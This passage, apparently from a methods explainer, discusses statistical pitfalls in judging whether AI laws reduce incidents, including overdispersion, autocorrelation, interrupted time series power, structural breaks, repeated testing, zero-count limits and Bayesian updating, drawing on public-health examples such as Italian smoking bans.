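The number α measures the extra variation, and α = 0 gives the Poisson model. With α = 0.5, a month with an average of 1 incident has a variance of 1.5, which is hard to distinguish from the Poisson value of 1. A month with an average of 10 has a variance of 60, six times the Poisson value. The negative binomial model therefore gives months with high averages less weight than the Poisson model. Switching models can change both the estimated effect and its interval, especially if one month contains a burst of related incidents. With only a few incidents, an evaluator can barely estimate α, so it makes sense to report how the result changes under several plausible values.

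Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other. A flaw in a widely used AI system might cause incidents for several months until the developer fixes it. This is autocorrelation, and evaluators commonly describe it with a number ρ, the share of one month's deviation from the trend that carries over to the next. When ρ is positive, each additional month brings less new information. In a long series it multiplies the variance of an average by about

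(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) found a median autocorrelation (ρ) of 0.23 in the public-health series with at least 100 data points. That value raises the variance by 60%, so an evaluator who ignores autocorrelation will report confidence intervals that are too narrow. ρ is also hard to estimate from a short series. For most series with fewer than 48 points, the confidence interval for ρ included both positive and negative values.

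### Six methods, 190 series

Turner and colleagues tested how much the choice of statistical method matters in practice. They took a random sample of 200 public-health studies published between 2013 and 2017 and obtained 190 time series, most by reading points off published graphs. They fitted the same linear segmented model to every series using six methods, which differ mainly in how they handle autocorrelation.

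The methods often disagreed about whether an effect was significant at the 5% level. Depending on the pair, two methods disagreed on 3% to 21% of the series for level changes and 6% to 25% for slope changes. The two methods that disagreed most were Newey–West, which fits an ordinary line and then adjusts its standard errors, and restricted maximum likelihood with a small-sample correction, which generally gave the widest confidence intervals. In 20% of the series, the level change was significant with Newey–West but not with the corrected method, and in 1% the reverse was true.

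This lets researchers pick the method that gives the answer they want, even without meaning to. None of the 200 studies reported a published protocol, which would have committed the researchers to a method in advance. Turner and colleagues recommend such protocols and advise against drawing conclusions from statistical significance alone.

Their results probably apply only roughly to AI incidents. They fitted straight lines to every series, including counts, so they did not compare Poisson and negative binomial models. Half of their series had 41 or more data points, while the first evaluations of AI laws may have fewer. Estimates from different methods tended to differ most in short series, so the choice of method could matter even more in those evaluations.

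### The price of estimating a trend

Comparing two averages requires estimating only two numbers. Segmented regression also requires estimating the slope of each line, which makes the estimate of the level change much less certain.

Wang and colleagues give the formulas from which one can work out the cost. Suppose each period has n months, and monthly counts vary around their line with variance σ². The average for each period has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has variance

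σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n.

The level change is the gap between the two lines at the law's date. Each line contributes σ²/n multiplied by

(average squared distance of the months from the law's date)/(average squared distance of the months from the middle of their period).

For months spread evenly over a period of length n, the top of this fraction is about n²/3 and the bottom is about n²/12, so the fraction is 4. The level change therefore has variance

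4σ²/n + 4σ²/n = 8σ²/n,

four times as large as before. The reason is that a fitted line is most certain in the middle of its data and least certain at the ends, and the law's date is at the end of both lines. With equal periods, assuming that the slope did not change at the law's date does not reduce the cost, because the evaluator still has to separate the jump from the common trend.

An interrupted time series estimate has four times the variance of the simple comparison, so it needs roughly four times as many incidents to reach the same power. Detecting a halving of the incident rate with 80% power therefore takes about 184 expected incidents per period, instead of about 46. A state with two incidents a year would need about 92 years of data on each side of the law.

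A trend estimated from few incidents is very uncertain, as in the earlier example of a state with six incidents in 36 months. If the six incidents are spread evenly, the best estimate is that the rate was constant, but the 95% interval for its annual change runs from a 60% fall to a 2.5-fold increase. Projecting the trend over the 12 months after the law gives a best estimate of two incidents, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 15. The state recorded one incident in that year, which is consistent with the law being useless, very effective or harmful.

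If evaluators leave out a trend that exists, they will attribute its effect to the law, however much data they collect. Including a trend when the underlying rate was constant gives an estimate that is right on average but may be too imprecise to be useful. With few incidents, evaluators cannot tell from the data whether there was a trend, so they have to decide whether to include one based on other evidence, such as how quickly the use of AI systems was growing.

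### Would the trend have continued?

This design depends on the assumption that the pre-period trend would have continued without the law. The assumption is weaker than temporal stability, since it allows incidents to rise or fall. The trend also accounts for many slow changes, such as people gradually becoming more careful with AI agents. But anything else that changes the trend at around the time of the law can still bias the estimate.

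The estimated effect of the same Italian ban can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. Gasparrini, Gorini and Barchielli (2009), in *On the relationship between smoking bans and incidence of acute myocardial infarction*, examined heart attacks among people aged 30 to 64 in Tuscany. With a linear trend, heart attacks were 5% lower in the year after the ban, with an interval for the rate ratio of 0.89 to 1.00. With a curved trend, which fitted the data significantly better, the estimated reduction disappeared, and the ratio was 1.01, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.10.

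The problem seen in Tuscany also arose in the United States. *The effects of smoke-free legislation on acute myocardial infarction*, a review that combined the results of many studies, cites conflicting results from 387 American counties, which also depended on whether the trend was modelled as linear. Most of the studies in the review had not considered a non-linear trend, so its overall estimate may overstate the laws' benefit.

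Barone-Adesi and colleagues used far more data, 936,519 admissions from all of Italy, and let each region's trend curve away from a linear national trend. Among people under 70, they estimated a rate ratio of 0.96 (interval 0.95 to 0.98) and about 7,100 fewer admissions by November 2006. They found no change in slope. For southern Italy the ratio was 0.97, a 3% reduction, which is much smaller than the 11% that the tutorial reports for Sicily. *A continuous data driven translational model to evaluate effectiveness* reports that the Sicilian data also cover only people under 70, so age does not explain the difference. Sicily may have benefited more than its neighbours, or the tutorial's simpler trend may have exaggerated the effect.

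Even the national estimate depends on only three years of data from before the ban. The admission rate for men under 70 was 253 per 100,000 in 2002, 250 in 2003 and 257 in 2004, then 248 and 250 in the first two years of the ban. If 2004 was the start of a lasting increase, the ban stopped it. If 2004 was just a high year, admissions would have fallen back anyway, and the ban had a smaller effect than the model estimates. The random error is small because the data include nearly a million admissions, but three years are too few to tell which explanation is right.

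A change in measurement can also alter a trend. Italian hospitals had been gradually adopting a new blood test for heart damage since 2000. A more sensitive test could make admissions rise for a few years and then level off once most hospitals used it. If that happened around 2005, it would look like an effect of the ban. Barone-Adesi and colleagues reply that new diagnostic criteria had less influence in Italy than elsewhere, and that they found similar falls for heart attacks and for related conditions. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows directly when hospitals adopted the test.

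### Placebo tests

No test can prove that a trend would have continued without the law, but an evaluator can look for signs that it wouldn't have. One way is to repeat the analysis using an earlier date when no law took effect. If the estimated "effect" at that date is large, ordinary changes in the series can probably produce an apparent effect without a law. The evaluator should use only data from before the real law, since its effect could otherwise distort the result.

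The Sicilian averages allow a crude test using a false start date for the ban, January 2004. Admissions rose from 757 a month in 2002 to 811 in 2003, and the same increase again would have brought them to 865 in 2004, which was the actual average. The calculation therefore shows no effect for the false ban and a fall of 11% for the real one. This supports the tutorial's result, but it tests only one false date, using two years of earlier data. With a longer pre-period, an evaluator could try many false dates and see how often a change as large as the real one appears.

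Another check uses an outcome that the law should not affect, or should affect much less. Barone-Adesi and colleagues decided in advance to analyse people aged 70 and over separately, because older people spend less time exposed to smoke in public places. Their rate ratio was 1.00, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.02. A change in how hospitals recorded heart disease would probably have affected both age groups, so this result makes that explanation less likely. This is the study's best evidence that the ban had an effect, though the check would not reveal a change that affected only younger people. *The Effect of a Smoking Ban on Hospitalization Rates* (Gaudreau, Sanford and colleagues, 2013) extended this check for a ban in Prince Edward Island, Canada, by also testing control conditions and a comparison province.

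For an AI law, the placebo outcome might be incidents involving systems too small for the law to cover. If those incidents fell at the same time as incidents involving covered systems, that would suggest that something other than the law was responsible, unless developers of small systems had voluntarily followed the same rules.

Placebo tests need statistical power as much as the main analysis does. In the state with two incidents a year, even the simple comparison would detect a real halving less than 2% of the time. A placebo test would detect a false halving, caused by a bend in the trend or a change in record-keeping, just as rarely, so a test that found nothing would provide almost no reassurance.

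## Why does a long record before a law not make up for a short one after it?

An evaluator of a new AI law will usually have years of incidents from before it and only months from after it. Adding older years makes the estimate of the old rate more precise, though each year adds less than the last, and only the months after the law provide information about the new rate. Older years are also more likely to describe systems that nobody uses any more, so going further back increases the risk of bias.

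### Precision depends on the shorter period

The typical error of the log rate ratio, √(1/y0 + 1/y1), has a floor. As the pre-period grows, 1/y0 shrinks towards zero, but 1/y1, which depends only on the incidents after the law, stays the same. Suppose 4 incidents followed the law. The approximate 95% interval then extends from the estimated rate ratio divided by the factor in this table to the estimate multiplied by it:

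| Incidents before the law | Factor |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.7 |

If the estimated ratio is 0.5, even perfect knowledge of the old rate leaves an interval of about 0.19 to 1.33.

The same limit affects the planning of a study. Let λ be the incident rate without the law, and t0 and t1 the lengths of the two periods. The earlier calculation for equal periods, which used the square roots of the counts, becomes

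√λ − √(λ/2) = 2.8 × ½ × √(1/t0 + 1/t1).

Squaring both sides and multiplying by t1 gives the number of incidents that the post-period would need to produce without the law, if the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a halving:

λt1 = 23 × (1 + t1/t0).

With equal periods this is 46, as before. With an unlimited pre-period it is 23, so the longest imaginable history cuts the requirement in half and no further. A state with 2 incidents a month would need these post-periods:

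| Record before the law | Months needed after it |
|---|---|
| 12 months | more than 240 |
| 24 months | 22 |
| 60 months | 14 |
| 120 months | 13 |
| Unlimited | 11.5 |

The first few years of pre-law records greatly shorten the post-law period needed, but the sixth to tenth years together shorten it by little more than a month. The first row shows that the rule also works in the other direction. If the pre-law period produced fewer than about 23 incidents, no post-law period is long enough. The state with 6 incidents in 36 months falls below that threshold. Even with an unlimited pre-law record at the same rate of two incidents a year, it would still need 11.5 years of data after the law.

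Extra data from before a law helps most when the record after it is already long. In May 1996 Ontario moved the closing time of its bars from 1 AM to 2 AM, and *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (2016) describes how researchers planned a study of late-night car deaths. They compared a 60-month series with an 84-month series that began two years earlier. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the chance of detecting a jump of one standard deviation was 76.3% for the shorter series and 86.7% for the longer one. Both series included at least two years of data from after the change.

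### How long would a silence have to last?

A law's supporters may point to a run of months with no incidents at all. Take again the state with 6 incidents in the 36 months before its law. If the rate did not change, the probability that all 6 would fall in the first 36 months of a record lasting 36 + s months is

(36/(36 + s))^6.

This is the one-sided p-value for s months without an incident, and it falls to 5% after about 23 months. Even if a law ended all incidents immediately, it would therefore take almost two years to get a significant result.

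If the evaluator knew that the old rate was exactly two incidents a year, the probability of seeing none in s months at that rate would be e^(−s/6), which falls to 5% after 18 months. Perfect knowledge of the past therefore shortens the wait by only five months. A real record of 60 incidents in 30 years would shorten it by nearly as much.

These figures assume that the law prevents every incident. If it only halved the rate, 23 months would pass without an incident about one time in seven.

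### What older data add to an estimate of the trend

A long record before the law helps more when the evaluator has to estimate a trend. The next table extends the earlier variance calculation, which assumed equal periods before and after the law, to longer periods before it. Variances are in units of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the monthly counts around their trend line and n is the number of months after the law.

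| Length of pre-period | No trend in the model | One trend throughout | Trend may change at the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as post-period | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 times as long | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 10 times as long | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If the same trend held before and after the law, a long record before it removes most of the uncertainty in estimating that trend. If the law may also have changed the slope, the evaluator must estimate the new slope from the post-period alone, and the variance never falls below 4, however long the earlier record is. *A Robust Interrupted Time Series Model for Analyzing Complex Healthcare Intervention Data* (2017) gives five time points in each period as the minimum for fitting such a model with autocorrelation, but cautions that this minimum does not indicate how many a useful study needs.

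The improvement in the "one trend throughout" column is the best argument for a long record, but each added year makes it less likely that a single trend held throughout.

### When the old trend is out of date

Suppose that a model fitted to old data projects 1% growth in incidents a month. By the time the law takes effect, true growth has risen to 6% a month because people have started to use AI agents for more of their work. The law does nothing. After 12 months, the ratio of actual to projected incidents is

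(1.06/1.01)^12 = 1.79,

so the law appears to have raised incidents by 79%. If the law had in fact halved the rate, it would appear to have reduced incidents by only 11% at that point, and from the fifteenth month it would look harmful. The error can also flatter a law. If growth had slowed from 6% to 1%, a useless law would appear after a year to have cut incidents by 44%.

More old data would not correct any of this. They would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong projection.

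A model can easily produce such a figure. Suppose incidents were steady for six years and then grew by 6% a month for two. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 96 monthly counts rises by only 0.9% a month, and by the law's date the actual count would be more than twice what the line predicts. An evaluator would notice the problem by plotting the line against the data before estimating any effect, but might miss it by looking only at the coefficients.

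Statisticians call a lasting change of this kind a structural break. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used an algorithm to look for breaks in the crash reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. It found five between January 2019 and February 2025, so stretches without a break averaged about a year. The likely causes include changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of operations by Cruise, a robotaxi company. The algorithm found only three breaks in media-reported incidents over the same period, two of which matched breaks in the crash reports. The evaluator's choice of database can therefore affect which months seem to belong to the same stable period.

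The same paper's media-based record of autonomous vehicle incidents covers 128 months but contains only 75 incidents. The number of vehicles on the road grew roughly a hundredfold over that time, so the early years describe a handful of test cars. For deepfakes, the paper dates the main break to March 2022 after adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, so an evaluator who relied on them would have dated the break about a year too late.

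Some breaks come from changes in what the record counts. A database may start to include near misses, or a legislature may widen the definition of a reportable incident. If the original reports still exist, an evaluator can reclassify the old incidents under the new definition. Otherwise it is safer to start the series at the change. Obsolete systems are a harder problem, because even accurate records of their incidents may be little help in estimating how often current systems would have failed without the law.

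### Choosing where the record should start

Dropping the years before a break removes bias but leaves fewer incidents to estimate the old rate. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) illustrates this tradeoff with 250 observations before a break and 250 after it. The average of all 500 misses the new mean by about half the difference between the old and new means. The average of the last 250 avoids that error but varies more by chance. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before the break can be best, because the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias.

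For incident counts, the answer depends on how many incidents the recent period contains. Suppose an evaluator has one year of data since a break and is deciding whether to add the year before it. If both counts are Poisson, adding the older year reduces the typical error (the mean squared error) under these conditions:

| Incidents expected in the recent year | The older year helps if its rate was |
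|---|---|
| 2 | up to 78% higher, or lower by any amount |
| 12 | between 45% lower and 37% higher |
| 100 | between 15% lower and 14% higher |

With only two incidents a year, even badly outdated data improve the estimate on average. But the usual confidence interval still can't be trusted, because it accounts for chance and not for the bias that outdated data introduce. A forecaster who keeps too much old data finds out when the next figures arrive, but an evaluator of a law can't check the counterfactual this way because it is never observed.

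Automatic methods can help when a series is long. In simulations with breaks or gradual changes, the method in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) reduced forecast error by at least 28% compared with using the full record. When there was no break, it did about as well as the full record. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, found that averaging forecasts from several windows beats using one, except when breaks are very small.

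These methods are weakest in the situation an AI evaluator is likely to face, where the break is recent. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* shows that the best window depends on the size and direction of the break, and a recent break leaves few data from which to estimate its size. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory procedure for choosing a window. A window can also be too short. In that paper's example, forecasters who used short windows during the financial crisis had left out earlier periods of turbulence.

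The practical alternative is a sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator repeats the estimate with several starting dates and publishes all the results. Suppose a state records 4, 4, 4, 8 and 16 incidents in the five years before a law and 20 in the year after it. An exponential trend fitted to different windows gives these results:

| Years used | Incidents projected without the law | Apparent effect of the law |
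|---|---|---|
| All five | 17 | 17% increase |
| Last four | 23 | 12% decrease |
| Last three | 32 | 38% decrease |

A researcher who published only one of these rows could have chosen the conclusion by choosing the row. Researchers sometimes change the window during a study. *Discrepancies in reporting of study design and analysis methods* compared 44 interrupted time series studies with their protocols and found potentially important discrepancies in the overall length of the series in 17. In 13 of those 17, the researchers gave no justification.

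An evaluator should therefore choose a main window before seeing the results and justify it with something other than the incident counts, such as the release of the first widely used agents. If windows with other starting dates give similar results, the choice of starting date matters little. All the estimates could still be wrong if the trend changed in the same month as the law.

### What simulations show about series length

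Researchers use simulations to find out how long a series needs to be. They generate thousands of artificial series with a known effect, analyse each one, and count how often the test detects the effect. The results vary widely, mainly because the simulations assume very different amounts of random variation.

Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated 10,000 time series for each combination of settings. The series had 10 to 100 time points and autocorrelation from −0.9 to 0.9, and the intervention came one third, half or two thirds of the way through. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, 20 time points were enough to detect a 30% increase in level with 80% power, and 50 were enough to detect a 25% increase. Series with 10 points gave unreliable results, and Linden advises caution with fewer than 20.

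Those encouraging figures don't carry over to sparse counts. Linden's series start at a level of 10 and have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, whereas a Poisson count with a mean of 10 has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. A 30% increase is therefore three standard deviations in Linden's series but slightly less than one for the Poisson count. A Poisson count's standard deviation is one tenth of its mean only when the mean is 100, so Linden's tables are a better guide for a state with 100 incidents a month than for one with 10.

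Linden also found that the timing of the intervention had no apparent effect on the detection of level changes. This is compatible with the argument for a longer post-period, because the simulations never placed the intervention later than two thirds of the way through the series. Moving a law from the midpoint to that position raises the variance of the estimated level change by only about 12%, according to the formula for a model with a slope change, and Linden's steps of 5 percentage points could easily hide a difference that small. If only the last tenth of the series comes after the law, the variance is almost three times that at the midpoint.

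Linden suggests collecting data more often in short studies, for example weekly instead of monthly. This can help with a measurement such as average waiting time, but it does little for rare incidents, because dividing 4 incidents among 52 weeks instead of 12 months adds no incidents.

Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025), in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, provide tables for series of up to 400 points with the policy at the midpoint. In their simulations with an autocorrelation of 0.5, the test detected a jump of one standard deviation of the random noise 45% of the time with 40 points, 70% with 100 and 94% with 200. They warn that the tables may not suit event data, which tend to be noisier, and their simulations leave out gradual effects and unrelated structural breaks. Results from short series may also be less reliable than these detection rates suggest.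 With 40 points, the test reported a significant effect 17% of the time when the true jump was a tenth of a standard deviation. Most of these were probably false alarms, since such a tiny effect should barely raise the rate above the 5% expected with no effect.

Beard and colleagues also simulated a case based on Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, with 160 months of data before the policy and 20 after it, starting from 650 hospital admissions per 100,000 people. The design had 80% power to detect a change in trend of 2.3 fewer admissions each month. Evaluators of the real policy attributed a 4.1% reduction to it, which Beard and colleagues convert to about 1.3 fewer each month. That is well below 2.3, although they describe the two figures as consistent. Even with 160 months of earlier data, the simulated study would probably have missed an effect of the size that evaluators reported.

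For counts, the closest guide is Liu, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses*. They simulated Poisson and negative binomial series of 18 to 96 points, with half the points after the intervention. Without correlation between neighbouring points, the chance of detecting a level change was:

| Total time points | 39% fall, Poisson | 63% fall, Poisson | 63% fall, negative binomial |
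|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 17% | 31% | 20% |
| 48 | 39% | 75% | 45% |
| 80 | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| 96 | 99% | 100% | 82% |

If each point is a month, detecting a 39% fall with 80% power takes 40 months before the law and 40 after it. The median series in the published studies that Turner and colleagues collected had 48 points in total. The last column of the table shows how much harder overdispersion makes it to detect a fall, even when the law prevents almost two thirds of incidents.

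Liu and colleagues ran only 200 simulations for each setting, so each percentage could be off by up to about 7 points. They acknowledge that their calculations account for the number of time points but not the number of observations behind each one, and that they do not address series with many zeros, which a record of AI incidents would probably have.

The best defence of short series comes from education research. In *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024) studied how pandemic school closures affected Dutch pupils' mathematics scores. They simulated tests at 6 to 20 time points with 100 to 1,500 pupils at each. With 500 pupils and a drop equal to 30% of a year's normal progress, eight time points were enough for 80% power. They conclude that researchers do not always need the 6, 8 or 12 points that textbooks recommend on each side of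 an intervention.

They are right about their own kind of data, because each time point averages the scores of at least 100 pupils, which keeps chance variation between points small. For an AI law, the corresponding sample size is the number of incidents, which may be zero in a given month.

In the real data, a short post-period made the estimate depend heavily on the choice of model, even with many pupils. One cohort had more than 30,000 pupils at each test but only three tests after the first closure. The estimated change in the pupils' rate of progress was −7.3 points in the basic model, −1.5 when van Leeuwen and colleagues added a second closure, and +24.8 when they instead allowed progress to follow a curve. In another cohort, with five tests after the closure, the same models gave −13.5, −12.8 and −9.0. Adding pupils reduces random error but does not help to tell these models apart,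 whereas the two extra tests helped a great deal. A model with both additions was unstable in both cohorts.

### Effects that arrive late

An evaluation with a short post-period can also miss an effect that is still growing. Suppose a law covers only new models, and its effect grows steadily over two years until it halves the incident rate. The average reduction during the first year is 12.5%. Even if the old rate is known exactly, detecting a 12.5% fall with 80% power takes about 470 expected incidents in that year, compared with 23 for an immediate halving. An evaluation after one year would therefore almost certainly find no significant effect, even though the law will eventually prevent half of all incidents.

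Some models estimate the delay instead of assuming that the effect starts on the law's date. *Assessing Health Care Interventions via an Interrupted Time Series Model* (Cruz, Gillen and colleagues, 2018) presents one that analyses several hospital units together and estimates how long a change in care takes to have an effect. Such a model needs enough data on both sides of each possible starting date. A single series with twelve months of data after a law has few observations after the later dates, so an evaluator would do better to set the expected delay in advance from the law's timetable.

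*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* covers 29 weeks after the bill passed. Britain was also enforcing its Online Safety Act during those weeks, and the researchers could not separate the two laws' effects on the forum. More weeks of data would at least show whether the rise in posts lasted.

### Looking early and often

Legislators and journalists will not wait years for a result, so evaluators will probably test an AI law's effect repeatedly as data arrive. Each test gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. If an evaluator uses the ordinary 5% threshold at every look, and about the same amount of new data arrives between looks, a law with no effect will appear to have one this often:

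| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

These figures apply to large counts. Tests on small counts are more cautious, but the chance still grows with every look.

Vaccine safety researchers also deal with this problem. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* reports that the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a monitoring system under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has analysed weekly data since the mid-2000s. One solution is alpha spending, which *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* covers in its review of such systems. Researchers decide in advance how to divide the total 5% risk of a false alarm among the planned looks. Five annual looks with a threshold of 1% each would keep the total at or below 5%. For the state with an exactly known rate of two incidents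 a year, a silence would then have to last about 28 months instead of 18 to meet the threshold.

Another solution is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which allows a look after every incident or every day. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes it for a drug suspected of raising a risk, and the same test can compare "the law halved the rate" with "the law did nothing". Let E be the number of incidents expected by now if the law did nothing, and x the number observed. The evaluator keeps track of

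0.5 × E − 0.69 × x.

This score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the data are if the law halved the incident rate than if it had no effect. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the evaluator concludes that the law halved the rate if the score rises above 2.77, and that it had no effect if the score falls below −1.56. The evaluator keeps monitoring while the score is between those limits.

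At an expected rate of two incidents a year, it would take 33 months without an incident to reach the upper limit, and each incident would add eight months. Three incidents in the first six months would reach the lower limit. The test also requires a reliable value for E. If the use of AI agents were growing and the evaluator did not account for it, E would be too low, and repeated looks at the data would add to the bias instead of correcting it.

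Vaccine monitors can use these stricter thresholds because a new vaccine may reach millions of people within months. In a state with two AI incidents a year, evaluators of a law would expect only two more incidents between annual analyses. They could still publish the count and its interval every year, as long as they had agreed beforehand on the threshold for claiming that the law had worked.

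## What can be concluded when there are very few incidents, or none?

A record with no incidents suggests that the true rate is probably not very high. How strongly it supports the claim that a law worked depends on how many incidents would have occurred without the law. If only one or two would have occurred, a count of zero is weak evidence. If the number was sixteen, as researchers estimated for mass shootings in Australia, chance is a poor explanation for the absence of incidents, but the cause is still open to dispute.

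### The rule of three

Dividing zero incidents by any exposure gives a rate of zero, which is rarely believable. An evaluator can instead ask how high the true rate could be. If it is λ and the exposure is t, the probability of no incidents is e^(−λt). A rate fits the record poorly if it would produce a count of zero less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that passes this test satisfies

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = −ln 0.05 = 3.00, and λ = 3/t.

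The rule of three sets the 95% upper limit on the incident rate at 3 divided by the exposure when no incidents are observed. A year without incidents is therefore compatible with a rate as high as three a year, and six months without incidents with a rate as high as six a year. If people used AI agents for 60 million hours without an incident, the upper limit would be one incident per 20 million hours.

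The limit rises with each incident that does occur:

| Incidents in one year | 95% upper limit on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 |

Doctors use the same rule, counting patients instead of years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who claimed complication rates of zero for new operations. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

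*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a standard example about a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the 167 patients given a new dye reacted, so the upper limit on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old one. With the old dye, 167 patients would have had no reactions 78% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about which dye is safer, and the high upper limit does not suggest that the new dye is dangerous. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new dye is safer.

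Whether an upper limit is a cautious estimate depends on how people use it. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using that limit as the actual rate is cautious about the test, but it makes the disorder look less likely. It would give her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, compared with the roughly 5% that Winkler and colleagues calculated by combining the same record with expert opinion.

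An evaluator could make a similar mistake with a law. Suppose a state recorded no incidents in the year before its law or the year after. If the evaluator used the limit of three a year as a cautious estimate of the incident rate before the law, the law would appear to have prevented three incidents.

### How much should a quiet year change an opinion?

An evaluator can calculate how probable the observed count is if the law worked and if it did nothing, a comparison the rule of three does not make. If a law had no effect and the state expected two incidents in the following year, the probability of seeing none would be e^(−2), or 13.5%. If the law instead halved the rate, the state would expect one incident, and the probability of seeing none would be e^(−1), or 36.8%. The second probability is 2.7 times the first. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures how strongly the data favour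 one hypothesis over another.

Bayes' rule combines this ratio with what someone believed beforehand:

odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor.

Someone who considered the two hypotheses equally likely started with odds of 1 to 1. After the quiet year, the odds are 2.7 to 1 that the law halved the rate, which is a probability of 2.7/3.7, or 73%.

If μ incidents were expected without an effect and x occurred, the factor in favour of a halving is

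e^(μ/2) × (1/2)^x.

Each incident therefore halves the factor. If two incidents would be expected under a useless law, observing one gives a factor of 1.36, which raises a 50% probability that the law works to 58%. Observing two gives a factor of 0.68, which lowers the same 50% to 40%. Seeing exactly as many incidents as expected under a useless law is thus only slight evidence that the law was useless.

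The next table shows the probability that the law halved the rate for people with different starting opinions:

| Belief before the data | No incidents | One incident | Two incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13% | 7% |
| 50% | 73% | 58% | 40% |
| 80% | 92% | 84% | 73% |

When only two incidents are expected in a year, one year of data is too little to make a sceptic and a supporter of the law agree, even if both read the data correctly. A sceptic who sees no incidents still thinks the law probably did not halve the rate, and a supporter who sees two still thinks it probably did.

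A law that ended all incidents would guarantee a year with none, so a count of zero favours that claim over "no effect" by a factor of 7.4. It favours a 25% reduction over "no effect" by a factor of only 1.6. Because a count of zero always fits the most extreme claim best, an evaluator needs a prior, a statement of how plausible effects of different sizes were before the data arrived.

For an incident rate, a convenient prior works like an imaginary record of a incidents in b years. After x incidents in t real years, the average estimate of the rate is

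(a + x)/(b + t).

Suppose three people each expect two incidents a year after the law, but with different degrees of confidence. The first is as confident as if they had seen 0.2 incidents in 0.1 years, the second as if they had seen 2 in one year, and the third as if they had seen 20 in ten years. After one year with no incidents, their estimates are 0.18, 1.0 and 1.8 incidents a year. The highest is ten times the lowest because their initial confidence differed.

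Some statisticians try to avoid this problem with "noninformative" priors, which are meant to add almost no information to the data. Winkler and colleagues show that this fails when the count is zero. If none of ten patients has a reaction, the 95% upper limit on the risk can be anywhere between almost zero and 24%, depending on which noninformative prior the analyst picks. They recommend using a prior based on real knowledge. In the dye example, they started from the old dye's risk and assumed a 95% chance that the new dye's risk was less than five times as high. This prior lowered the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%.

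An evaluator of an AI law could base a prior on what similar laws achieved in other industries, and on whether companies changed how they test and release models. People will disagree about how much weight to give that evidence. Publishing the results under both a sceptic's prior and a supporter's prior lets readers see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

### Why weak studies exaggerate

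When a low-powered study finds a significant effect, the estimate is usually too large, because only a large estimate can pass the significance threshold.

Suppose an evaluator expects 4 incidents without the law and knows this figure exactly. If the law had no effect, the chance of seeing none is 1.8%, and the chance of seeing one or none is 9.2%. Only a count of zero is therefore significant at the one-sided 5% level. If the law halves the rate, 2 incidents are expected, and a count of zero occurs 13.5% of the time. In those cases, the estimated reduction is 100%, twice the true effect. In the other 86.5% of cases, the result is not significant, and an evaluator who relies on significance fails to detect the law's effect.

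The problem fades as the expected count grows. In this table, the law always halves the rate:

| Incidents expected without the law | Highest significant count | Chance of a significant result | Average estimated reduction when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 14% | 100% |
| 10 | 4 | 44% | 70% |
| 30 | 20 | 92% | 52% |

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. For estimates with normally distributed errors, the ratio is only 1.12 when power is 80%, but exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power falls below about 50%. Below about 10%, significant results also have the wrong sign fairly often.

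The main example is a study of 2,972 people, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The standard error was 3.3 percentage points, so a difference had to exceed about 6.5 points to be statistically significant. Previous research on the sex ratio suggested that the true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from this study would overstate its size eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

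Gelman and Carlin recommend checking any significant result by assuming an effect size from outside the study and working out what a significant result would look like. For an AI law, the evaluator would assume a plausible reduction in incidents, perhaps 25%. If 4 incidents were expected without the law and it prevented a quarter of them, the count would be zero 5% of the time. The estimated reduction would then be 100%, four times the true reduction.

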